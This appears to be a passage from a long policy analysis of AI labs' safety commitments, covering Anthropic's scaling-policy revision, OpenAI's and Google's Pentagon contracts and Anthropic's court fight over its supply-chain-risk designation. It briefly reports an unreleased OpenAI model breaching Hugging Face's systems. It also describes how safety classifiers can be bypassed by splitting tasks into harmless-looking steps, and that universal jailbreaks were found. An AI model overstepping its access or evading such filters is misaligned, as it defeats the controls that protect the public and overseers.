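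This is real evidence that the company will give up sales for safety even when no rule requires it. But Anthropic had just raised a large sum from its share sale, and it can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes. Under the old promise, outsiders would have known in advance what had to happen before work could resume. The revision's handling of ambiguous tests looks like adaptation, but its handling of competition looks like drift.

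### OpenAI's rule about rivals

OpenAI loosened its commitment in 2025 by adding a provision to its Preparedness Framework, the company's counterpart to the RSP. The provision lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a risky model without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would publicly announce any such adjustment.

No known contract required this provision. OpenAI was negotiating large investments that year, but SoftBank's published condition concerned the company's legal form. The provision has an effect similar to that of a selection criterion, because it already allows OpenAI to loosen its own restrictions if customers prefer a less restricted rival.

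A defender could argue that safeguards lose their value once the same danger is available elsewhere. If a rival's model will explain how to make a weapon, OpenAI's refusal to explain it prevents little, whether or not OpenAI has customers. But a lab without customers would lose nothing by keeping the safeguard, so permission to relax it is useful only because of competition. A second unsafe model may also add to the danger, for instance by reaching more people or being better at the task. Nor does a provision that can only relax a safeguard supply a stricter replacement.

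In 2026, OpenAI acted more strictly than the provision required. In August, after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, the company paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It also announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The company's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

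The rewrite could show a lab tightening its rules to its own disadvantage. OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. This would be stricter than anything in the 2025 provision. But OpenAI called full safety cases, meaning evidence-based arguments that a risk is under control, an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to codify its practices. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company contains, tests and monitors its models from training to release. Until OpenAI publishes a finished replacement, the framework with the 2025 provision remains its formal commitment.

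### Whether the old rules were commitments

The labs' best defence is that they wrote the old rules before anyone knew much about the technology. OpenAI could not tell whether "military" covered a software repair project, and Anthropic found its thresholds did not produce clear answers. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the new RSP inside Anthropic but was not there when it made the original promises, thinks specific commitments were a mistake and public goals work better. Anthropic also points out that it could have kept the old structure and defined the higher safeguards so loosely that it would always comply. Rewriting the rule openly is more honest than that kind of decoupling, and it gives critics something definite to object to.

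Critics reply that a rule dropped when it starts to bind was never a commitment. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic had abandoned many promises, including one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. The promise to pause had value only because competition might one day make pausing unattractive. Anthropic gave competition as its reason for removing the promise, though competition was foreseeable in 2023.

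The claim that acting alone achieves little also conflicts with Anthropic's own account of the first RSP. The company says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months and that the ideas informed laws in California, New York and the European Union. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes this as a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy good practices to compete for staff and customers. If that works, rivals may also copy a retreat. Anthropic can fairly answer that publishing a framework is much easier than pausing for a long time, so the spread of frameworks does not show that rivals would join a pause.

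The pauses of 2026 make this argument more concrete. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI says it suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models despite the competitive disadvantage and without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards. It now wants common standards so that careful companies do not fall behind. Both labs have therefore shown that they can pause alone for weeks, but not yet that they could do so for a year, which is closer to what the old RSP might have demanded.

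Amodei answered the broader charge of drift in a reply to Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's draft AI bill. As Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei cited expensive choices the company had made: strict biological filters, a delayed model, the dispute with the Pentagon and a refusal to sell to Chinese companies. Calvin's list included the new RSP and a separate document, written to meet legal requirements, that he said contained no binding rules on how Anthropic uses models internally. Both lists can be accurate, since Amodei's is evidence about the company's present leaders and Calvin's is about what would restrain them, or their successors, if they changed their minds.

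A lab that wants to adapt its rules without letting them drift could make them slower to change. Anthropic's board must approve revisions to the RSP after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company must publish each revision with a record of what changed. But it may publish on the day the new version takes effect, so outsiders have no guaranteed chance to object first. The company has issued nine versions in less than three years. A notice period of a few months, waived for changes that make the rules stricter, would still let a lab correct its mistakes but would make it harder to drop a promise in time for a particular model or contract.

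## Accepting the client's terms while keeping technical limits

OpenAI tried to keep both its red lines and the Pentagon's business. On 27 February 2026, the day the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic collapsed, it agreed to let the military use its models on classified networks for "all lawful purposes". The conflict was over how the military could use the models, and no published term ties OpenAI's payment to a score. OpenAI maintained that a lab can safely accept a broad use condition if it keeps control of the software that enforces its own limits.

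OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines. The Pentagon may not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. Four protections support these limits: the contract's wording, cloud-only deployment, a safety stack that OpenAI runs, and OpenAI staff with security clearances.

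### What the contract forbids

The contract's ban on autonomous weapons is narrower than the red line. The Pentagon may not use the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or its own policy requires human control. If none of these requires human control, the published clause doesn't either. The ban on automated decisions has the same gap, because it covers only decisions that already need human approval under the same rules.

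A change in Pentagon policy could therefore loosen the ban without anyone amending the contract. OpenAI denies this, arguing that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it signed. The published text only partly supports that reading. It gives a date for one policy, the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, but only in a requirement to test autonomous systems before deployment. The sentence about human control and the permission for all lawful purposes are undated. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous writers who consulted a national security lawyer, called OpenAI's interpretation highly non-standard. The question became more pressing in June, when Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive.

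Even if the directive's wording could not change, it would not protect much. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" without defining "appropriate", and the US government calls the term flexible, so the institution that wants to use a weapon also decides how much judgment is appropriate.

OpenAI could end the contract if the Pentagon broke it, but it would first have to learn of the breach. It would also have to be fairly sure that a court would agree, since a company that wrongly ends a contract may have to pay damages. Vague wording makes it harder to predict what a court would decide.

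### What the technical limits can catch

Under cloud-only deployment, the model runs on remote servers and never on an edge device, such as a computer inside a drone. OpenAI argues that this rules out fully autonomous weapons, because they would need a model on board. But a guest post on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that a model in the cloud could steer a weapon remotely, as human pilots do with drones. An enemy could stop such a weapon by jamming the connection, so cloud-only deployment rules out autonomous weapons that must work without a connection, but not all autonomous weapons.

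Keeping the model in the cloud supports OpenAI's safety stack. If the Pentagon had its own copy, OpenAI could not see the requests or update the filters. In the cloud, OpenAI can supplement the refusals it trains into the model with classifiers, programs that check requests and answers for signs of forbidden use.

A classifier can check a request but not how someone uses the answer. Suppose an analyst asks for a program that groups phone locations by time and place. The request is harmless if the phones belong to enemy soldiers, but the analyst could later run the same program on data about Americans without using the model again. A classifier can also miss a long task that staff divide into ordinary-looking steps, and skilled users may bypass the filters directly. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* cites a report by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body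 that tests models, whose researchers could find "universal jailbreaks" for every system. These methods defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request.

It is unclear whether OpenAI may block a lawful use that crosses a red line. Unless it may, its filters help to enforce the contract but add no new limit. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over the safety stack, which suggests that it may block such uses, but it also accepted "all lawful purposes". Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert whom Transformer quotes, said the answer depends on contract language that nobody has published.

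Cleared staff could notice misuse that software misses. But the engineers' main job is to help the military use the product, and reporting a customer they work beside every day would take courage. They may also see little of how the product is used. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes an OpenAI contract amendment that The Intercept obtained through a public-records lawsuit. The amendment, dated 27 February, allows the company's engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. It confirms that OpenAI agreed to send people, but not that they can inspect or stop anything.

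Anthropic's experience suggests that a supplier may know little about how its model is used. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Anthropic's model in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. An American airstrike on the first day of that war killed 120 schoolchildren. When Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in the strike, he said he did not know.

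### The surveillance amendment

The first published version of OpenAI's contract did not clearly forbid what OpenAI said it forbade. Critics focused on data the government buys. Data brokers sell records of people's phone locations and the websites they visit, and a model could combine millions of these records into profiles of individuals. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Fortune (2026) that current US law does not restrict or prohibit this.

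Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, first claimed that the Pentagon had no legal authority to do this. Transformer countered that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had told Congress in 2021 that it bought bulk location data and did not believe it needed a warrant. Mulligan later conceded that OpenAI could not stop an agency from buying data, but maintained that the contract prohibited mass domestic surveillance. She did not respond when Transformer pressed her to say where.

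OpenAI and the Pentagon added new language on 2 March. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, acknowledged that the original wording had "left legitimate questions unanswered", as TechRadar reported.

| | Published wording, 28 February | Addition, 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden activity | "unconstrained monitoring" | "domestic surveillance", including "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" |
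| Data covered | "private information" | Also "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information" |
| Intent | Not mentioned | The use must be intentional |
| Link to existing law | "as consistent with these authorities" | "Consistent with applicable laws" |
| Military intelligence agencies | Not mentioned | Excluded unless they sign a new agreement, according to OpenAI |

The addition was a real improvement. Under the old wording, the Pentagon could have argued that purchased data was not private, or that any constraint at all made the monitoring acceptable. If an officer now told the model to track a particular American using purchased phone records, the Pentagon would have a much harder time arguing that this was permitted.

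Bulk collection is less clear. Laperruque (2026), a surveillance specialist, objected in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* that the government usually describes its collection of Americans' data as incidental. His example was US Special Operations Command's purchase of location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1% of them were American, the military obtained data on 980,000 Americans, arguably without any "intentional" surveillance.

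The government has also long maintained that "surveillance" means collecting data, not searching data it already holds. OpenAI has a good reply, which is that the new clause expressly covers the "use" of purchased data. But the clause forbids such use only as part of tracking, surveillance or monitoring, and the published text defines none of these words. A dispute over their meaning might never reach a judge, because the executive branch has not disclosed why it thinks its data purchases are constitutional, and no independent court has ruled on the purchases.

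Excluding the intelligence agencies could matter more than the new definitions, since those agencies do much of the Pentagon's bulk data work. Laperruque called the restriction meaningful but asked what would stop an agency from getting another part of the Pentagon to run its searches. OpenAI has not published a clause containing the exclusion. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept (2026) that he did not believe some of what OpenAI had said about the deal. Carson is not a neutral judge, since he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds. OpenAI could still answer him by publishing the clause.

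The exclusion also applies to only one agreement, not everything OpenAI sells the military. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* found that OpenAI had a separate $3.5 million contract with the Pentagon's cyberwarfare command when it made the announcement. That command is distinct from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic spying agency, but one officer has led both at once.

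### Whether OpenAI's terms protect more than Anthropic's

OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified use, including Anthropic's. It was comparing its terms with Anthropic's original contract, which is not fully public. Anthropic's February requests are better documented, and they are a more useful comparison because the Pentagon rejected them.

| Subject | OpenAI's terms | What Anthropic reportedly wanted | Stricter |
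|---|---|---|---|
| Purchased data about Americans | No deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring | A binding promise not to use its model on such data in bulk | Anthropic |
| The NSA | No access without a new agreement | Access to material collected under foreign intelligence law | OpenAI |
| Autonomous weapons | A ban where law or policy requires human control, and no edge deployment | A contractual ban on fully autonomous weapons | Anthropic in the contract; unclear overall |
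| High-stakes automated decisions | A ban where the rules require human approval | No separate red line | OpenAI |
| Control of safeguards | OpenAI runs the safety stack | Not public | Unknown |

OpenAI's claim is strongest on the range of its protections, which include an extra red line and technical controls that could catch misuse a contract alone would miss. It is weakest on purchased data and autonomous weapons, the two subjects that divided Anthropic and the Pentagon, where OpenAI's contract leaves more room for interpretation. Outsiders can't say which set of terms would protect the public better overall without knowing whether the safety stack can block lawful uses.

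The Pentagon's behaviour is a further reason for doubt. According to press reports that Transformer cites, the talks with Anthropic failed because Emil Michael wanted to allow analysis of bulk commercial data. Three days later, the Pentagon agreed to wording that OpenAI presented as a ban on surveillance with such data. The Pentagon may have given OpenAI, a friendlier supplier, what it had refused Anthropic, particularly after losing its main alternative. It may also have thought the new wording would restrict it little. Both explanations fit the public facts, and the second would mean that OpenAI and its client understand the same clause differently.

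### Google's agreement

Google gave up more control over its safeguards two months later, if reports of its contract are accurate. On 28 April, The Information reported that Google had amended its existing Pentagon contract to allow classified use of its models for "any lawful government purpose". Weatherbed (2026), in *Google and Pentagon reportedly agree on deal for 'any lawful' use*, reports that Google must also help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks, and that it has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making".

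These details come from one anonymous source, and Reuters could not verify them. A source separately confirmed the broad permission to Axios (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026). Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, also described the lack of a veto and the promise to modify filters in a post that Fortune (2026) quoted.

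Google's contract reportedly says, in wording that Reuters repeated, that the models "should not be used for" mass surveillance of Americans, or for autonomous weapons, "without appropriate human oversight and control". "Should not" is weaker than the "shall not" in OpenAI's amendment and reads more like advice than a prohibition. The final phrase could also apply to both activities, in which case the clause would allow mass surveillance with appropriate human oversight.

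The duty to adjust filters matters more than the choice of verb. OpenAI claims the final decision over its safety stack, while Google has apparently agreed to help its client change the safeguards, so they serve the client rather than limit it. Some adjustments would be reasonable, because a filter made for the public might stop a military doctor from asking about nerve gas. A lab could adjust that filter and still refuse to remove others, but the reported terms don't give Google the right to refuse.

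After an internal ethics review, Google withdrew in February from a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice controls for drone swarms, according to Tom's Hardware. A company can therefore limit what it builds for a client even when it has little say over how the client uses its general models.

Less is known about the other suppliers. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that xAI signed without apparent restrictions. According to Barnes (2026) in *Pentagon Makes Deals With A.I. Companies to Expand Classified Work*, the Pentagon announced agreements with several large technology companies on 1 May and said they had accepted "any lawful use". Those companies may have negotiated private limits, as OpenAI did.

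### What later documents added

By the end of November, neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon had published a case in which the safety stack blocked, or failed to block, a classified request. The later evidence comes from letters, policies and contract papers.

In a letter to Amnesty International on 12 May, OpenAI (2026) repeated that its red lines were in the contract. But more than ten weeks after signing, it described the technical guardrails as something it "will incorporate". Deployment may not have begun by then, so this does not prove that the military was using the models without guardrails. OpenAI also wrote that it would "work with the Department to remediate" any forbidden use it found, which is milder than its earlier statement that it could end the contract.

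Trump's June memorandum requires the government to approve material changes, which put OpenAI's control of its filters in doubt. OpenAI had said it would enforce its red lines partly by "running and updating classifiers". If each update counts as a material change, OpenAI still runs the safety stack but needs government approval to update its classifiers.

OpenAI then defined its red lines more loosely. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), published on 8 July, introduced principles that also cover OpenAI's existing Pentagon work. Under these principles, human judgment over force "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action", but people must make informed decisions about the type of target, the area, the duration and other constraints. OpenAI gives targeting systems extra scrutiny but does not ban them outright.

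OpenAI considers this consistent with its ban on directing autonomous weapons, but many people would call a weapon autonomous if it chose its own targets within an area a commander had approved. The company may be right that such a weapon can be safer than a hurried human, but someone who read only the February red line would not have expected OpenAI to leave room for it. In the principles, OpenAI also accepts that its view of some highly sensitive work "may appropriately be limited", which weakens its February assurance that it could independently verify compliance.

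The contract papers released in September suggest that the Pentagon wanted fewer refusals from the start. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates" in an updated version of OpenAI's contract. A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI had accepted that version. OpenAI says the released text was an earlier draft, that it rejected the phrase and that the final contract omits it. The Pentagon also denies agreeing to the phrase. A government lawyer confirmed that the text was final, then withdrew the confirmation within hours.

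This is the closest the public record comes to a performance metric that conflicts with a lab's safeguards, although nothing suggests that payment depended on it. A refusal rate is easy to measure, but correct and mistaken refusals raise it equally. If OpenAI did get the phrase removed, it defended its technical limits in a negotiation it had no reason to expect would become public.

In the same papers, OpenAI's 27 February amendment has a section called "System Oversight" that the government blacked out completely. The Intercept found no such section in the papers for Google and xAI, but the government had not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks, so this is weak evidence about how the companies compare.

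### A seat at the table, a safeguard or decoupling

OpenAI presented the deal partly as a way to influence what came next. It asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms and to settle with Anthropic, and it planned to join a working group on AI and privacy. In July it said it supported legislation on the riskiest military uses. Its position gave it some influence, since it won the surveillance amendment within days, though after strong public criticism. But Google's reported terms were weaker, so either the Pentagon did not offer Google the same terms or Google did not want them.

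OpenAI has never called the arrangement temporary, though that description would be fair if the company used its access to obtain firmer limits in law or in its next contract. The prototype agreement lasts two years, so the Pentagon must decide in 2027 whether to continue the work. By then it will have several other suppliers on its classified networks, so OpenAI may well have had more bargaining power in March 2026, when Anthropic had just gone, than it will have at renewal.

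The technical limits could become a lasting safeguard, and they are the best part of the agreement. A filter works on every request without waiting for a lawyer or a court, and OpenAI can improve it as misuse changes. The value of these limits depends on whether OpenAI can refuse a lawful request and keep its contract. The published clauses do not establish that it can, and the June memorandum makes that less likely.

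Decoupling is a more serious charge, because it requires evidence that daily practice departs from the public commitment. OpenAI's published contract clearly falls short of its red lines, but its safety stack might make up the difference. On the present evidence, OpenAI has gained a chance to influence its client while relying on a safeguard that no outsider has been able to check. Google's reported terms come closer to decoupling, since the company still publicly opposes mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight but has agreed to help adjust the filters that might prevent them.

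Two disclosures would do most to settle the matter. The first is the clause that decides what happens when the safety stack blocks a lawful use, along with any terms in the oversight section on changing the filters. Publishing these terms would not reveal any military operation. If the clause lets OpenAI refuse such a use, the red lines restrict the Pentagon more than the rest of the contract does. If the Pentagon can overrule the filters, the red lines restrict it no more than the law does.

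The second is a record of how many requests the filters blocked for crossing a red line, how many of those the Pentagon called lawful, and whether OpenAI then loosened any limits. Congressional committees or an inspector general could examine the details in secret and publish the totals. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* describes an initiative, begun in August, to give such bodies tools and training for overseeing AI. OpenAI's own Pentagon contract would be an obvious place to start. A total of zero could mean that nobody had tried to cross a red line or that the filters had missed every attempt, so the reviewers would also have to send forbidden requests themselves and check whether the filters blocked them.

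## Refusing a term: Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic had much less technical control over the Pentagon's use of its models than OpenAI claims to have. It could not see what military users asked Claude, its main model, or stop Claude from answering. It relied instead on a usage policy that the companies supplying Claude to the Pentagon had accepted. The dispute that led to Anthropic's exclusion was about a use condition in this policy.

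### What Anthropic already supplied

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The most detailed public account of the relationship is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote it, ruled mostly for Anthropic but relied largely on facts the government did not dispute.

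By January 2026, the Pentagon's terms allowed it to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. Anthropic had conceded more than the exceptions it had described in public. Throughout, the terms banned the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks people without a human decision.

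At first, the Pentagon did not treat these bans as a security problem. While they were in force, it cleared Anthropic for top secret work after 18 months of vetting and awarded the company the July 2025 prototype contract.

The government later cited problems at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the ordinary commercial model refused some staff requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice or disliked the fix. Still, the episode shows that refusals meant for the public can accidentally obstruct a legitimate government user.

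### The two red lines

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its platform for staff, and told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Hegseth extended this demand to all AI suppliers in January. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two bans.

Dario Amodei explained the refusal in emails to Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon. He argued that Claude could not yet run lethal weapons reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, he wrote that existing law did not account for what AI can do with information about Americans. Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information than its user intended.

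Anthropic's argument about weapons is technical and would no longer apply if models became reliable enough. Its objection to surveillance is mostly about rights, and would become stronger with a more capable model. *US Federal Government And Anthropic* (Harris and Cho) quotes the company calling mass domestic surveillance "a violation of fundamental rights".

The bans left the Pentagon free to do most of what it wanted. Amodei wrote in February that Anthropic had never objected to any particular military operation. In June, he told Bloomberg that even if Claude had played a part in the airstrike that killed schoolchildren in Iran, that would not have crossed Anthropic's red lines. The weapons ban therefore depends on whether a person makes the decision to attack, not on how much harm follows. Someone who mainly fears that AI will help people choose the wrong targets would find it too weak.

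Anthropic could fairly say that it was asking for little, since its bans covered so few uses. The Pentagon could answer that such narrow bans were hardly worth losing a contract over, unless Anthropic wanted to establish a supplier's right to impose them. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

Michael's only evidence for this charge was his account of a meeting on 4 December, where he said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to a red line. Lin treated this as an offer of flexibility, since the ban would otherwise have had no exceptions. It was still a poor offer, because a commander under attack may not have time to call Anthropic.

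### The ultimatum and the penalties

The private emails stayed polite, and Amodei offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. But both sides also argued their case in public. Amodei published an essay in January calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and he discussed the subject in a New York Times interview on 12 February.

Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which he said would let him force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. These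 threats are hard to reconcile, since designating Anthropic a risk implies that Claude is too dangerous to use, while forcing the company to supply it implies that the government needs it.

Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. President Trump announced the first penalty at 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline.

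| Date | Measure | Effect | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump's post on Truth Social | Told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for some to phase it out | Lin blocked it |
| 27 February | Hegseth's post on X | Barred any company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic" | Lin blocked it |
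| 3 March | Hegseth's designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Excluded Anthropic from contracts involving national security systems | Lin set it aside |
| 3 March | Hegseth's designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Removed Claude from the Pentagon's systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon | In force |

On 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the § 3252 designation, Michael wrote the four-page memorandum justifying it. On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice, Michael sent the company new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here". By then OpenAI had agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks.

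Anthropic sued on 9 March. It had to file in two courts because a challenge to a § 4713 decision goes directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, while Lin's court in California could hear the other claims.

### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March and ruled against them on 27 August. She found mainly that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. To prove this, the company had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the penalties would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial reason for them. The government could still have won by showing that it would have imposed the same penalties if Anthropic had kept quiet.

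The evidence of motive came largely from the officials' words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". In his memorandum, Michael attributed the growing risk partly to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The two bans had been in place for two years, but nobody at the Pentagon had recorded a supply chain concern about them until the argument became public.

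The government replied that a silent refusal would have led to the same assessment. Lin rejected this, in part because the Pentagon said it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of what the contract allowed. If that was the concern, accepting the Pentagon's terms on 27 February would not have resolved it.

That inference is open to question. Hegseth's threat on 24 February was conditional, and he apparently would not have carried it out if Anthropic had signed. This suggests the refusal mattered a great deal, even if the publicity made the punishment harsher.

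Lin's reading of the law does not depend on this point. Section 3252 addresses the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a sensitive system. Lin held that this risk involves covert acts, such as planting malicious code, and not an open disagreement over contract terms.

The facts also did not support a fear of sabotage. Anthropic cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon is running it. It can only supply a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation, but the government gave up that claim during the case and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version.

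Hegseth had also skipped steps that the law requires. There was no evidence that he had seriously considered less drastic measures, and he did not discuss any in his letters to Congress. Under Pentagon rules, the under secretary for intelligence should have written the risk assessment, but Michael wrote it while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. Lin also found that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond first, since the company could easily have corrected the mistake about its access to deployed models.

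In the same ruling, Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also did not order anyone to buy Claude, so the Pentagon can still lawfully end its contracts and choose another supplier.

### The appeals court's ruling

The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's supply of AI during a war. On 25 September, a three-judge panel upheld the designation two to one. Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Neomi Rao joined him and Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

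The two laws use similar words, but the differences proved decisive.

| | § 3252 | § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Last verb in the list of harmful acts | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
| Whether the supplier must have a bad motive | Yes, according to Lin | No, according to the majority; yes, according to Henderson |

Katsas took "manipulate" to include arranging or controlling how a product works, for good reasons or bad. In his view, Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it not to do certain things. myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, an Associated Press story, quotes him as having "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions". He considered those intentions legally irrelevant because the law concerned "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He had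 "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute.

Henderson objected that a general word at the end of a list should take its meaning from the words before it. For example, a rule against stealing, forging or otherwise handling library books presumably does not stop a librarian from shelving them. The earlier items in § 4713 include sabotage and maliciously adding unwanted functions, so she read "manipulate" as requiring subversion or deceit. She warned that the government could otherwise designate any contractor that enforces a lawful restriction the government dislikes.

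Her reading seems to fit a law about supply chain security better, since nearly every software company controls how its product works. But the majority has a reasonable textual argument, because Congress chose different words in the two statutes and "any person" is broader than "an adversary".

The majority also accepted Hegseth's claim that no less drastic measure would work. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Katsas thought the Pentagon could make a "clean break" instead of conducting a slow and uncertain review of every system that used Claude. He held that the urgency justified excluding Anthropic before hearing its objections.

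### Where the two courts disagree

The wording of the statutes explains why the courts defined a supply chain risk differently, but not why they disagreed about speech. Katsas found that the Pentagon had removed Anthropic for refusing a contract term, and noted that officials had kept doing business with the company through years of public advocacy on AI safety. Lin considered much the same history and concluded that officials stopped tolerating the advocacy once it was about the Pentagon.

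The courts differed partly because they were judging different measures. Lin reviewed a ban covering every federal agency and an order cutting Anthropic off from all military contractors, even for work unrelated to defence. Those measures are hard to see as ordinary purchasing decisions. The D.C. Circuit was considering a narrower exclusion from Pentagon work, which a client might want after any failed negotiation. But Hegseth made both supply chain designations on the same day, and it would be odd if speech had motivated only one of them.

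On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argues in its petition that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. It also challenges the panel's findings on notice and retaliation.

The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. Three cases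 are a small sample, and the request was still pending when he wrote.

### What refusing cost

The contract itself was a small loss. Its $200 million ceiling was about 4% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, and 0.6% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

The penalties put far more money at risk. An Anthropic executive told Lin's court that if all the measures stood, the company's 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars" and defence contractors and similar clients would cut their spending by 50 to 100%. The table uses $2 billion as the minimum meaning of "multiple billions" and $5 billion as an illustration.

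| Amount | Multiple of the contract ceiling | Share of 2025 revenue | Share of revenue, January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 1 | 4% | 0.6% |
| $2 billion | 10 | 43% | 6% |
| $5 billion | 25 | 109% | 15% |

These are forecasts by a company with an interest in a high number, and they assume penalties that Lin blocked within a month. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic says the designation has already cost it billions. The evidence in Lin's order doesn't establish losses of that size. It includes one partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract that switched to a rival's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than 100 business customers that contacted Anthropic, worried about the dispute.

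The potential loss was much larger than the contract because Hegseth also targeted defence contractors' use of Claude. A contractor that used Claude to write software for the military would have to replace it, and under Hegseth's post on X, it would also have had to stop using Claude for everything else.

That order could have reached Amazon and Google, which both work for the military and together handled more than $2 billion of Anthropic's sales in 2025. If Hegseth had enforced it against them, Anthropic could have lost ten times the value of its Pentagon contract in sales through those two companies alone. Without their computing power, it might also have struggled to run its models for anyone else.

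The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised this part of the order, but Hegseth never withdrew it, and it remained in effect until Lin suspended it on 26 March. Meanwhile, law firms were advising contractors to reconsider their relationships with Anthropic, which suggests that a threat can make a supplier lose business before any court decides whether it is legal.

The surviving designation is narrower but still reaches beyond the Pentagon's direct purchases. Contractors may not use Claude "as part of the performance" of a Pentagon contract. National Law Review notes that this phrase is unclear and might cover an accounting program built on Claude that a contractor uses across the whole company. Some contractors may drop Anthropic to avoid the problem.

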